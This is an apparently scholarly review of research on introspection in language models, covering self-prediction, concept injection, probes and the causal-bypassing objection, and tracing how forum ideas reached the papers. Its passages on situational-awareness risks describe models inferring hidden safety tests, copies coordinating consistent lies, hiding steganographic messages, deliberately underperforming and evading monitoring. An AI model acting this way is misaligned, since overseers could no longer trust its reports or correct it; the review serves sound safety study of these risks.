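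A more serious problem is that the questions are about English rather than the model, so a model with access to its probabilities might have no reason to use it. In fact, the largest models identified the grammatical sentence more often when asked than a comparison of their probabilities did. A more direct test would be to ask the model which sentence it would be more likely to write. The results show that models do not spontaneously use their probabilities when judging grammar, but leave open whether they could. The researchers accept that another setting, perhaps with larger commercial models, might reveal introspection.

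### Two definitions and a test about temperature

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a much more permissive standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that the definition's plausibility depends on which causal processes it allows.

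Comșa and Shanahan's example was temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, while at high temperatures it often takes unlikely ones. They asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as introspection because the temperature had shaped the sentence that led to the judgement.

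Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, and his body temperature caused the reading, but he has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They propose that introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Introspection can still be mistaken. A model that judges its temperature setting from a sentence it wrote fails this requirement, because another reader could make the same judgement. A model would pass if it could read the setting from its internal workings and an outsider would need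 much more computation to find it. They argue that the requirement matters in practice, because if a model's self-reports are no better than an outsider's guesses, researchers could use those guesses instead.

Song and colleagues tested the elephant example on two OpenAI and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always called its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the animal was fictional. The models were evidently judging their temperature by how strange the sentence was, which depended far more on the instructions than on the actual temperature.

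A second study compared judgements from the model that had just written a sentence, the same model in a separate conversation, and different models. The last two groups, the outside judges, saw the sentence and knew what kind of sentence the writer had been asked for. The writers were no more accurate than the outside judges, and neither did better than guessing. The writers may have been at a disadvantage, because a model that wrote its sentence at a temperature of 1.5 also had to write its judgement at 1.5, while the outside judges ran at zero.

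The study gives no sign of privileged access to temperature, but it does little to decide between the definitions. A model that reliably worked out its temperature from its own text would meet the lightweight definition but not the stricter one. The models in the study couldn't do this, so they also failed the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy. The case for the stricter definition therefore rests mostly on the thermometer argument.

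The stricter definition also leaves unclear whether the outsider may run the model or only study records of its behaviour. Song and colleagues say that an outsider could find out a model's temperature by prompting it. By the same reasoning, an outsider could find the second letter of Llama's next country by asking Llama to continue the list, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter. Llama's self-predictions would then not count as introspection. Yet Song and colleagues cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access. Whether they are right depends on whether the outsider may run the model.

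### Information in a model's own states

A model can report private information about itself only if its internal states contain some. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information without asking models to report anything. It used probes, simple statistical classifiers trained on a model's activations, to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations at the end of the question, before it answered, and others used activations from a different model reading the same question.

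The questions covered general facts and mathematics, and the main models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full set of questions, a model's own activations were mostly no more useful than the best alternative. Seo and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in 2025 and doubted that models have private knowledge of their own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding the effect. On about 80% of the factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong. If Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will succeed, they therefore also predict fairly well whether Llama will, even if they contain nothing about Llama. So the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had used the same idea in 2022, looking at questions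 that only one of their two models got right.

The table gives results from a version of the analysis that also included the larger Qwen3 32B. Each figure is the score with the model's own activations minus the best score with another model's. For these scores, as in Kadavath and colleagues' study, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model whose success the probe predicts | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
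|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

Nine of the twelve differences on factual questions were statistically significant, and none of those on mathematics were. In the main analysis, which excluded the larger model, all nine factual comparisons were significant. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage comes from how a model retrieves facts from memory, which differs between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on structure that every model can detect.

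These effects are small, and the choice of questions may exaggerate them. On every question in this test, the other model's result is the opposite of the one the probe has to predict, so any sign of the other model's own success pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. The results are still evidence of private information, since such a sign is itself private information about the other model. The study shows that models have some factual self-knowledge they could report, but because the researchers' classifiers read the activations, it leaves open whether the models can use that knowledge when asked.

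### Why privileged access may not be enough

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, by which they mean that a report depends on more than the text the model received. They argue that some widely discussed experiments fail even this condition.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran one of these tests. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they loved or hated her. They measured the model's activations along a chosen direction and used the results to sort the descriptions into two groups. Then they showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, which suggested that it could read its own activations.

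But the groups often matched an obvious difference in the descriptions, such as whether the action was wrong, so the model could have sorted them by meaning. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before using them to find a direction. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions that they found without such labels. For these, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, although it used only the word representations that enter the model's first layer.

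The same thing happened with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicts between what a model has learned and a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to say which of three levels its belief in the true answer had reached. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%.

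These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack it. Shuffling the labels produces a direction with no particular meaning, and a model might have access to its meaningful states without being able to read every possible direction.

The second condition is what Singh and colleagues call second-order computation. For introspection in the strong sense, a model needs a representation about its own representations, such as one with the content "my answer was a guess". It is not enough for an output to depend on the model's internal states, because every output does. For example, a model uses its representation of a film review's mood when it labels the review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

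They illustrate the difference with an imaginary alarm that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold. The alarm could be very reliable without representing anything about the state it responds to. Its reports might be identical to those of a real monitor, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers would need situations in which the alarm and the monitor behave differently, and eventually evidence from inside the model. In their view, the self-simulation that may explain the results in *Looking Inward* meets the first condition but not the second.

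Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophical accounts of introspection have weaker requirements. According to one, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. According to another, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Researchers may also not need the second condition for practical purposes. A developer who wants to detect tampering with a model would find a reliable alarm very useful, whether or not it counts as introspection.

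### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Introspection in LLMs* distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it. In the other, they put information into the model and ask it for a report. The best-known test of the second kind is concept injection, from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. Concept injection lets researchers compare the model's report with a known internal state.

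To make a steering vector for the concept of bread, for instance, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. The prompt didn't mention bread, but on some trials he added the bread vector to the model's activations while it answered.

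A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, identified the concept correctly and reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. When nothing was injected, none of the publicly released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the 20% rate is weak evidence of what current models can do.

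The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones made it produce garbled text. In one case, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. To check whether the vectors simply made the model say "yes" more often, he also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

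Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through a process inside the model and not through the model reading its own output. The report must also draw on an internal representation that the model is in that state, which is close to Singh and colleagues' second condition. He says his experiments offer only indirect evidence for this last requirement. A model with a strong tendency to say "bread" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without any awareness of the tendency. Answering whether it notices an unusual thought seems to require a further step.

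### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald reported a much larger version of the experiment, with 821 concepts and two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When there was no injection, neither model claimed to notice one, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With an injection, the results depended heavily on the layer. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen claimed an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Llama's highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

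"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had a vague sense of the concept, they might have guessed related words, such as "ship" or "beach" when the concept was "ocean".

The two abilities also differed in timing. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it claimed to notice something almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, then name the right word because the injection gradually pushes it into the answer.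 They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice something real about their own minds and then make up an explanation.

Their controls also raise some doubt about the detection. Lindsey had used unrelated questions to test for a general tendency to say "yes". Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that closely resembled the original one, and at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection because, at the settings they selected, Qwen reported its own injection more often than it agreed to these other claims. But part of the apparent detection is evidently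 a greater willingness to agree to strange suggestions.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered three answers (an injection, a manipulation of the text, or neither), Llama did little better than chance and usually chose the injection. Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models may therefore have been responding to anything odd about the conversation.

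This does not show that they had no access to their states. As Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor a thought without knowing where it came from. There is also some contrary evidence from a separate experiment on Claude, in which Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could name the concept more often than chance when he asked about their "thoughts", and they could still copy the sentence correctly when he asked about the text. Naming the concept is easier than detecting an injection, but the result suggests that the models did not simply mistake the concept for something they had read.

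### The causal-bypassing objection

Experiments on concept injection and learned self-description share a possible flaw. In both, researchers change something inside a model and check whether its self-report changes too. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a LessWrong post by Morris and Plunkett (2025), points out that the change may affect the report without acting through the state that the report describes. For example, fine-tuning on gambles might give a model a preference for risk and, separately, a stored belief that it takes risks. The model's report that it takes risks would then be true, but it would depend on the stored belief rather than the preference.

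This matters because stored beliefs can become outdated. If the model behaved cautiously when given a new kind of choice, a report based on the stored belief would still describe it as a risk-taker, while a report that depended on its actual tendencies could change with them.

Morris and Plunkett first thought that concept injection was the only experiment to avoid the problem. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with injection, so they reasoned that it could produce the words "I notice an injected thought" only through the unusual state it creates. They applied this argument only to noticing the injection, since the vector could easily make a model mention capital letters.

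A commenter was not convinced. An injected concept might make a model more likely to mention that concept, the commenter suggested, and claiming to notice an injection would be a convenient way to do so. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who has bet that he can work "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything. The playwright has her say yes so that she can describe an aardvark, and he needs no view about what she really experiences.

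Lindsey responded with a new version of the prompt, which told the model to name a concept of its own choice if it noticed no injection, so it could mention the injected concept whether or not it reported an injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. The commenter called this decent evidence but asked for more experiments, and Morris and Plunkett added a note that concept injection might not avoid the problem after all. The discussion also produced an idea for a harder test, in which the prompt would say that any injections are about some other concept. A model that was merely biased toward mentioning the injected concept would then be pushed toward denying an injection.

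The results from Qwen also count somewhat against the playwright explanation. If Qwen said "yes" so that it could mention the ocean, it should usually have done so, but it was much more likely to say "apple". A different kind of bypass remains possible. For example, injections might make Qwen more agreeable.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau tried to answer the objection for learned preferences by looking at which parts of a model produce its choices and its reports. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters with random preferences, as in Plunkett's earlier study of GPT-4o, and saved the model at two points in training. At the first point, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At the second, these correlations were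 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices, and it learned to describe them without being trained on descriptions.

The researchers then added a small adapter to each saved version to teach it one new character's preferences. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both models chose accurately but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part of it contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Layer 38 was the most important for reporting in both groups. It was also the most important for choosing in the accurate reporters, but in the others choosing depended most on layer 49.

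As a check, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that their reports and choices use the same stored preferences, and it makes a separately stored belief about those preferences less likely, at least in this artificial setting.

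The comparison would be more convincing if every model had reported accurately. The experiment separates accurate reporters from inaccurate ones, but the objection is about models that report accurately for the wrong reason. Researchers could create such models by training them directly on written descriptions of their preferences, then check whether the similarity score identifies them. The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlap, so researchers can't yet use the method to judge a single model. Even a high score would show only that the model has access to its preferences, not that it observes how it reaches a decision.

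### Disagreements about definitions and about results

Some of these disputes would remain if everyone accepted the same data. The table shows how three definitions would classify the same cases.

| Case | Lightweight definition | More reliable than an outsider at the same cost | Second-order representation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model correctly works out its temperature from its own text | Introspection | Not introspection | Not introspection |
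| A model computes its response internally and reports one letter of it | Introspection | Depends on whether the outsider may run the model | Not introspection |
| An internal alarm reports unusual activations | Introspection | Introspection, if an outsider would need more computation to find them | Not introspection |

Lederman and Mahowald studied open models after an injection, as did Singh and colleagues. Both groups think that the models respond to something unusual but do not reliably identify it. Lederman and Mahowald call this introspection because they require only detecting an anomaly in one's own processing, but Singh and colleagues do not, because a simple alarm would produce the same reports.

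The dispute over self-prediction is harder to classify. Song, Hu and Mahowald and Binder and colleagues reached opposite findings about privileged access, but the findings don't contradict each other. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models on grammar without training them to predict themselves, while Binder and colleagues tested models trained to predict their own responses. They also disagree about how similar the comparison model should be to the model it predicts, which is partly a question of what "privileged" means. An experiment could still narrow the disagreement by training a close relative of Llama to predict Llama. If the relative predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, similarity would be enough to explain Binder and colleagues' result.

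Other disagreements are about facts. Ashuach and colleagues found private information about factual answers where earlier studies had found none, and traced the difference to the choice of test questions. Whether Claude can tell an injection from an odd prompt is also a factual question, but Singh and colleagues could not test it because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access the activations of the Claude models Lindsey used.

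## What the papers cite as their sources

Researchers who test self-knowledge in language models say in their papers which earlier work they consider closest to their own, and which texts they used and for what purpose. These statements are the most direct evidence of where the experiments came from, although they can be incomplete.

### Forum posts in the reference lists

In the counts below, a reference is a forum post if its entry names LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum as the place of publication. A work that a paper lists twice is counted twice. The counts cover both the October 2024 version and the 2025 conference version of *Looking Inward*, the first version of *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, the November 2025 text by Bozoukov's team, and the March 2026 text by Naphade's team.

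| Paper | Closest earlier work | Forum posts among all references | Philosophy and psychology | Why the question matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, 2024 | Research on whether models "know what they know" | 1 of 57, on TruthfulQA scores | Two works by Schwitzgebel, one on moral status, one survey of consciousness researchers | Honesty, interpretability and moral status, but also a risk of deception |
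| Binder and colleagues, 2025 | The same research, no longer called the closest | 1 of 75, the same post | The same four, plus 15 more | Whether models know things about themselves that their training data do not imply |
| Song and colleagues | Comşa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition | 0 of 11 | Armstrong, Byrne, Nisbett and Wilson | Self-reports are useful only if they beat an outsider's judgement |
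| Bozoukov and colleagues | *Tell me about yourself* | 0 of 12 | None, apart from Comşa and Shanahan | Self-aware models might hide their abilities in tests |
| Naphade and colleagues | A study of self-prediction, apparently *Looking Inward* | 1 of 32, on a method for examining a model's layers | Nine works, on topics such as metacognition and memory | Better explanations and stated uncertainty, but also a risk that models evade monitoring |

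These five lists contain only two different forum posts, and neither is about self-knowledge. Naphade's team cites one of them, a 2020 LessWrong post by nostalgebraist that introduced the "logit lens", a method that shows what a model would output if its processing stopped at a given layer. The team used it to find the layer at which a model's prediction of its later decision began to differ from its immediate answer.

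Direct citations therefore give almost no sign that the forums influenced these papers. But a citation count can't detect an idea that began on a forum and reached the researchers through a paper, or show why they cited a work. *Looking Inward* illustrates both limits, because its authors explain their background at length and revised that explanation between versions.

### How *Looking Inward* describes its background

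In the 2024 version, Binder and colleagues say that the research closest to their own is on whether models "know what they know", and they cite Lin and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues. They consider it a variant of self-prediction when a model predicts whether it will answer a question correctly, because the model is predicting a property of its own answer, in this case its truth rather than, say, its second letter. They note that a model that has settled on "Togo" can work out the second letter from the answer alone, but whether an answer is true depends on facts the model may not have.

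Binder and colleagues then describe two ways this older research could reveal introspection. Researchers can train a model to predict its success on one set of questions and test it on a very different set. If the model had learned only which features make a question hard, that knowledge probably wouldn't carry over. Researchers can also compare the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on the first one's record. Binder and colleagues name Kadavath's paper as the one that tried this and describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

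This passage is the best evidence in the paper about where its main experiment came from. In it, the team identifies an earlier version of the comparison between two models, by a company laboratory, and treats the two experiments as analogous. The team doesn't say it took the design from there. It may have found the earlier work later, since researchers often find the closest precedent only when they write the related-work section.

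The question about hypothetical behaviour has a separate precedent in a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and her co-authors, which Binder and colleagues cite. They say that training enabled their models to succeed at a task on which Chen's models had failed. Perez and Long had proposed the same kind of question, but Binder and colleagues cite them mainly for the idea that accurate self-reports could help researchers find out whether a model has moral status. Perez and Long both co-wrote *Looking Inward*, so the team knew about the rest of their proposal.

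This version draws less on philosophy. It cites an encyclopedia article by Schwitzgebel for the comparison with human introspection, and his 2008 paper for the warning that people's reports about themselves can be unreliable.

The only forum post that Binder and colleagues cite also appears in their discussion of moral status. They concede that trusting a model's statements about its internal states may seem far-fetched, but argue that models have already become more reliable, partly because developers have trained them to be truthful. The post, which covers TruthfulQA scores, is one of three sources they cite for this. The experiment and the argument for it would be the same without the post.

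### Situational awareness as a risk

The 2024 version treats situational awareness mostly as a reason for caution. Binder and colleagues worry that a model could learn things about itself through introspection that its developers never intended it to know, and they give three examples.

In the first example, a company keeps information about its safety tests out of a model's training data so that the model can't prepare for them. A model with detailed knowledge of what it does and doesn't know might notice the gap and infer something about the tests. In the second, two copies of a model receive different prompts and can't communicate, but each works out what the other would say, so they tell consistent lies. This would weaken any method that looks for dishonesty by checking whether a model's answers agree. The third example is steganography. A model that knows how it tends to interpret a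 text could leave hidden messages that only its copies would understand.

Concerns about deceptive AI influenced the discussion and also which side effects the researchers tested for. After training models to predict themselves, the researchers tested whether the models had become better at coordinating with copies of themselves, deliberately underperforming and hiding messages. They found no clear improvement on existing tests from OpenAI. They also used the Situational Awareness Dataset. The main comparison between two models would make sense without these concerns.

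Kokotajlo had suggested that introspection might even hinder deception. Binder and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, though one might expect them to if they had worked from his document.

### What changed in the conference version

For the 2025 version, Binder and colleagues removed moral status from the abstract and moved the discussion of benefits and risks to an appendix. In the main text, "situational awareness" now appears only in the name of the dataset. They still begin the related work section with research on what models know, but no longer call it the closest. However, they describe the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues as "similar to our Cross-Prediction Experiment", so the connection between the two designs is at least as clear as before.

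A new appendix relates the paper to psychology and philosophy and cites most of the 15 additional works from those fields. The psychological part compares the experiment with studies of people, including one by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants said how they would act in a moral dilemma and then faced a real version one or two weeks later. Binder and colleagues point out that people can't easily forget their earlier answers, which may affect what they do. A language model has no memory of other conversations, so researchers can ask for its prediction in one and observe its behaviour in another without either influencing the other.

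The philosophical part takes three conditions from Schwitzgebel's encyclopedia article, which most accounts of introspection share, and argues that the experiment is compatible with all of them:

- Introspection is about mental states or events, not about affairs outside the mind.
- It gives people knowledge of their own minds only.
- It concerns what is happening now or happened very recently, as opposed to what one has to retrieve from memory.

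The second condition fits the paper's own definition well. For the third, Binder and colleagues argue that a model remembers only its training data and the current conversation, and their definition already accounts for both. Their case for the first condition is weaker. They say that a model's behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, so facts about that behaviour are either mental or closely based on mental facts. But a pocket calculator's output also depends entirely on what someone types in, and nobody would call it mental.

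The dates matter more than the quality of these arguments, because the experiments and their main results were public in October 2024, before the appendix existed. Most of the philosophy and psychology in the published paper therefore shows how the authors came to relate their work to those fields, and shows very little about where the design came from. A reader who had only the conference version could easily overestimate the influence of academic psychology.

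One of the added references also shows that a missing citation can prove little. Robert Long, who co-wrote *Looking Inward*, published *Introspective Capabilities in Large Language Models* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in September 2023. His article is about exactly the same subject, but the 2024 version of *Looking Inward* doesn't cite it.

Neither version mentions Kokotajlo's proposal. It had apparently been on LessWrong for about eight months when the first version appeared, so the team could have cited it. But as the case of Long's article shows, the missing citation doesn't establish that they didn't know about it. Although the proposal resembles their experiment, they had less need to cite it because they could cite Kadavath and colleagues for the comparison.

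### The route through papers on situational awareness

Binder and colleagues cite three papers when they explain situational awareness in *Looking Inward*: *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann; *Taken out of context* by Berglund and colleagues; and *Me, Myself, and AI* by Laine and colleagues. All three connect *Looking Inward* to earlier thinking about AI risk.

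The paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann provides the clearest indirect link to a forum text. In the introduction to *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues cite it for the danger that a model which understands its own position may use that knowledge to get around human oversight, and they return to this danger in their discussion of risks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann credit the term "situational awareness" to Cotra, whose 2022 post contains recognisably the same idea.

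This fully counts as indirect descent, but only for one reason for caring about introspection. Cotra's post doesn't propose asking two models to predict the same behaviour, and Binder and colleagues don't cite Ngo, Chan and Mindermann for anything like that.

Binder and colleagues list *Taken out of context* twice in their references, citing one entry for situational awareness and the other for out-of-context reasoning, which they contrast with introspection. The paper's subtitle is *On measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, so it had already connected the two subjects. By 2024, a researcher could learn about out-of-context reasoning as a technical problem from this paper without reading any forum post about deception.

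Its authors include Kokotajlo, as well as Owain Evans and Tomasz Korbak, who both worked on *Looking Inward*. The reference list contains this paper, which Kokotajlo co-wrote on a closely related subject, but not his own proposal for testing introspection. This is evidence that he was in contact with two members of the team, but it does not show that they discussed the proposal.

*Me, Myself, and AI*, from July 2024, introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that one of the dataset's tasks asked models to predict their own output in a hypothetical situation, and that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did somewhat well. Another task described a situation in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked the model which it would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance on this task.

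Research on situational awareness had therefore produced a self-prediction test three months before *Looking Inward* appeared. This makes it harder to separate the concern about deception, which came from the forums, from the experimental method, which came from academic work. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one of the tasks resembles their own, but they use the dataset to test how far their training generalizes and don't present it as a model for their design. They added training and a comparison with a second model, and they still name the work by Kadavath and colleagues as the precedent for the comparison.

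### Reasons borrowed from other papers

Later papers cite *Looking Inward* for its results, and some also seem to have taken their reasons from it. Song and colleagues start from Comşa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. They cite the philosophers David Armstrong and Alex Byrne for the usual view that introspection is a distinctive and direct way of knowing one's own mind, and they cite Nisbett and Wilson when they explain that introspection doesn't have to be perfectly reliable.

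Song and colleagues cite "Section 7" of *Looking Inward* for the practical benefits of introspection, which they name as honesty, interpretability and calibration. Their reference list gives the conference version, in which Section 7 is a short statement about reproducing the results. The discussion they mean is in Section 7 of the 2024 version. They evidently used the earlier version and listed the later one, so even a correct reference may not identify the version that influenced an author.

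Another entry in the same list looks like a mistake. Alongside Armstrong and Byrne, Song and colleagues cite a 1963 article about how context affects the production and perception of speech, whose title has no obvious connection with introspection. Anyone who sorted the references by title alone would count a work on speech among the paper's influences.

The paper by Naphade and colleagues uses psychology more than any other in the table, mainly to classify its tests. They compare a model predicting a word of its next response to how the brain predicts a movement's immediate effects. They compare predicting a decision that will follow long reasoning to imagining oneself in a distant future situation, and working out which prompt produced a response to theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions from what they do.

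The benchmark takes its structure from these comparisons, but probably not all of its tasks. In *Looking Inward*, models had already predicted the first, second or third word of a response. Naphade and colleagues also repeat that paper's argument based on comparing models, and support it with the faulty reference that seems to be meant for *Looking Inward*.

The end of their paper resembles *Looking Inward* even more closely. It discusses honesty, interpretability, moral status and the risks of situational awareness, in the same order as the 2024 version. It mentions hidden messages and deliberate underperformance, and contrasts easy-to-verify knowledge with hard-to-verify knowledge, as Binder and colleagues did. It also cites four works, by Askell, Makelov, Ngo and Carlsmith and their co-authors, that are missing from the paper's own reference list but appear in that of *Looking Inward*.

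The most likely explanation for so many matching details is that Naphade and colleagues took this part of their argument, with its references, from *Looking Inward*. A shared interest in AI safety would not explain so close a match. If they did take it from there, Cotra's concern passed through at least two papers before it reached them, and they could have repeated it without reading her post or the paper that credits her.

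Bozoukov and colleagues raise the same kind of concern, that self-awareness might allow models to conceal their abilities and underperform in evaluations, but they cite no source for it. This is consistent with Merton's "obliteration by incorporation", though they may simply have thought the point too obvious to need support. The papers they cite are about language models and methods for changing them. They took their three tasks from *Tell me about yourself* and their main hypothesis from Wang and colleagues.

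### Where concept injection came from

The sources for concept injection are more varied. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey cites earlier evidence that models can estimate what they know, predict their own behaviour, identify tendencies they have learned and recognise their own outputs. Lindsey says most of this work compared a model's statements with its behaviour but not with its activations. His experiment makes that second comparison using steering vectors, which other researchers had used for different purposes.

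The nearest precedent for Lindsey's question is the study by Ji-An and colleagues. He considers their evidence suggestive but open to the objection about meaning that Singh and colleagues also raised. On the dispute over self-prediction, he cites both *Looking Inward* and the criticism by Song, Hu and Mahowald.

Lindsey notes that some people call the internal representation his definition requires a "higher-order thought". The term comes from theories in the philosophy of mind that say a mental state is conscious if the person has a suitable thought about it. Lindsey doesn't claim that a model with such a representation would be conscious.

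Lindsey's main practical reason for the research is that grounded answers about a model's reasoning would make its behaviour easier to understand. He mentions deception and scheming in one sentence, as a more speculative possibility. He cites *Me, Myself, and AI* as earlier experimental work on self-prediction, whereas Binder's team cites it as an account of AI risk.

### Academic ancestry, forum ancestry or both

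None of the eight papers is based mainly on ideas from forums. A paper counts as drawing on a forum if an idea that can be traced to one shaped what the researchers tested or why they thought it important. The researchers' concern about AI safety is not enough evidence by itself.

*Looking Inward* has links to both academic research and the forums. Its passage on whether models "know what they know" connects its central experiment to laboratory research on calibration, and its discussion of situational awareness connects part of its motivation to Cotra through Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. The academic link is stronger because it concerns the experiment itself. Naphade and colleagues also have both links, but theirs to the forums is weaker because it depends on their closing discussion, which they seem to have taken from *Looking Inward*. Their classification of tasks comes from psychology.

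*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* draws mainly on academic work. It opens by replying to Comşa and Shanahan, and the practical benefits it takes from *Looking Inward* concern honesty and interpretability, not the dangers of a model that understands its situation. Lindsey's paper also draws mainly on academic work, since he presents his experiment as a way to close a gap in earlier research on models. A LessWrong discussion later led him to try a new version of the prompt, but the original experiment had already appeared.

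Judging by their content rather than a count of their references, two other papers fit best in the academic group, though more provisionally than the rest. Song, Hu and Mahowald studied judgements about grammar and cite Nisbett and Wilson, which points to linguistics and psychology. Plunkett and colleagues seem to combine psychology with the newer research on fine-tuned models. They compared their models' accuracy with that of people in similar experiments, and Lindsey describes their study as an extension of *Tell me about yourself*.

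*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* has the most direct connection to a forum discussion. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau designed its experiment to answer the causal-bypassing objection, which Morris and Plunkett had published on LessWrong the year before. The fictional characters and numerical preferences came from Plunkett's earlier study of GPT-4o, so this paper too draws on both a forum post and earlier research.

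The ideas in the paper by Bozoukov and colleagues are the hardest to trace. Its methods come from the machine-learning papers it cites, but Bozoukov and colleagues don't say where they encountered their stated concern about hidden abilities, which is common in writing on AI risk, including on the forums. They could have found it in *Looking Inward*, which they cite and which discusses deliberate underperformance with a reference to a 2024 research paper, or they could have known it from conversation.

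## What authors, shared collaborators and forum posts add

Interviews, shared authorship and online discussions mostly point to the same origins for the *Looking Inward* experiment as its reference list does. They also show that forum readers criticised the experiment and perhaps helped to change it, which the references don't show.

### What Owain Evans says about his reasons

In his June 2025 interview with Filan, Evans gave two reasons for studying introspection. The first was that a model might develop a goal its developers never intended, such as pleasing users even when that makes its answers less accurate, and an honest model with access to that fact could report it. The second was moral status, because a model's reports of suffering would be better evidence if researchers knew that it could draw on something besides its training data and its prompt.

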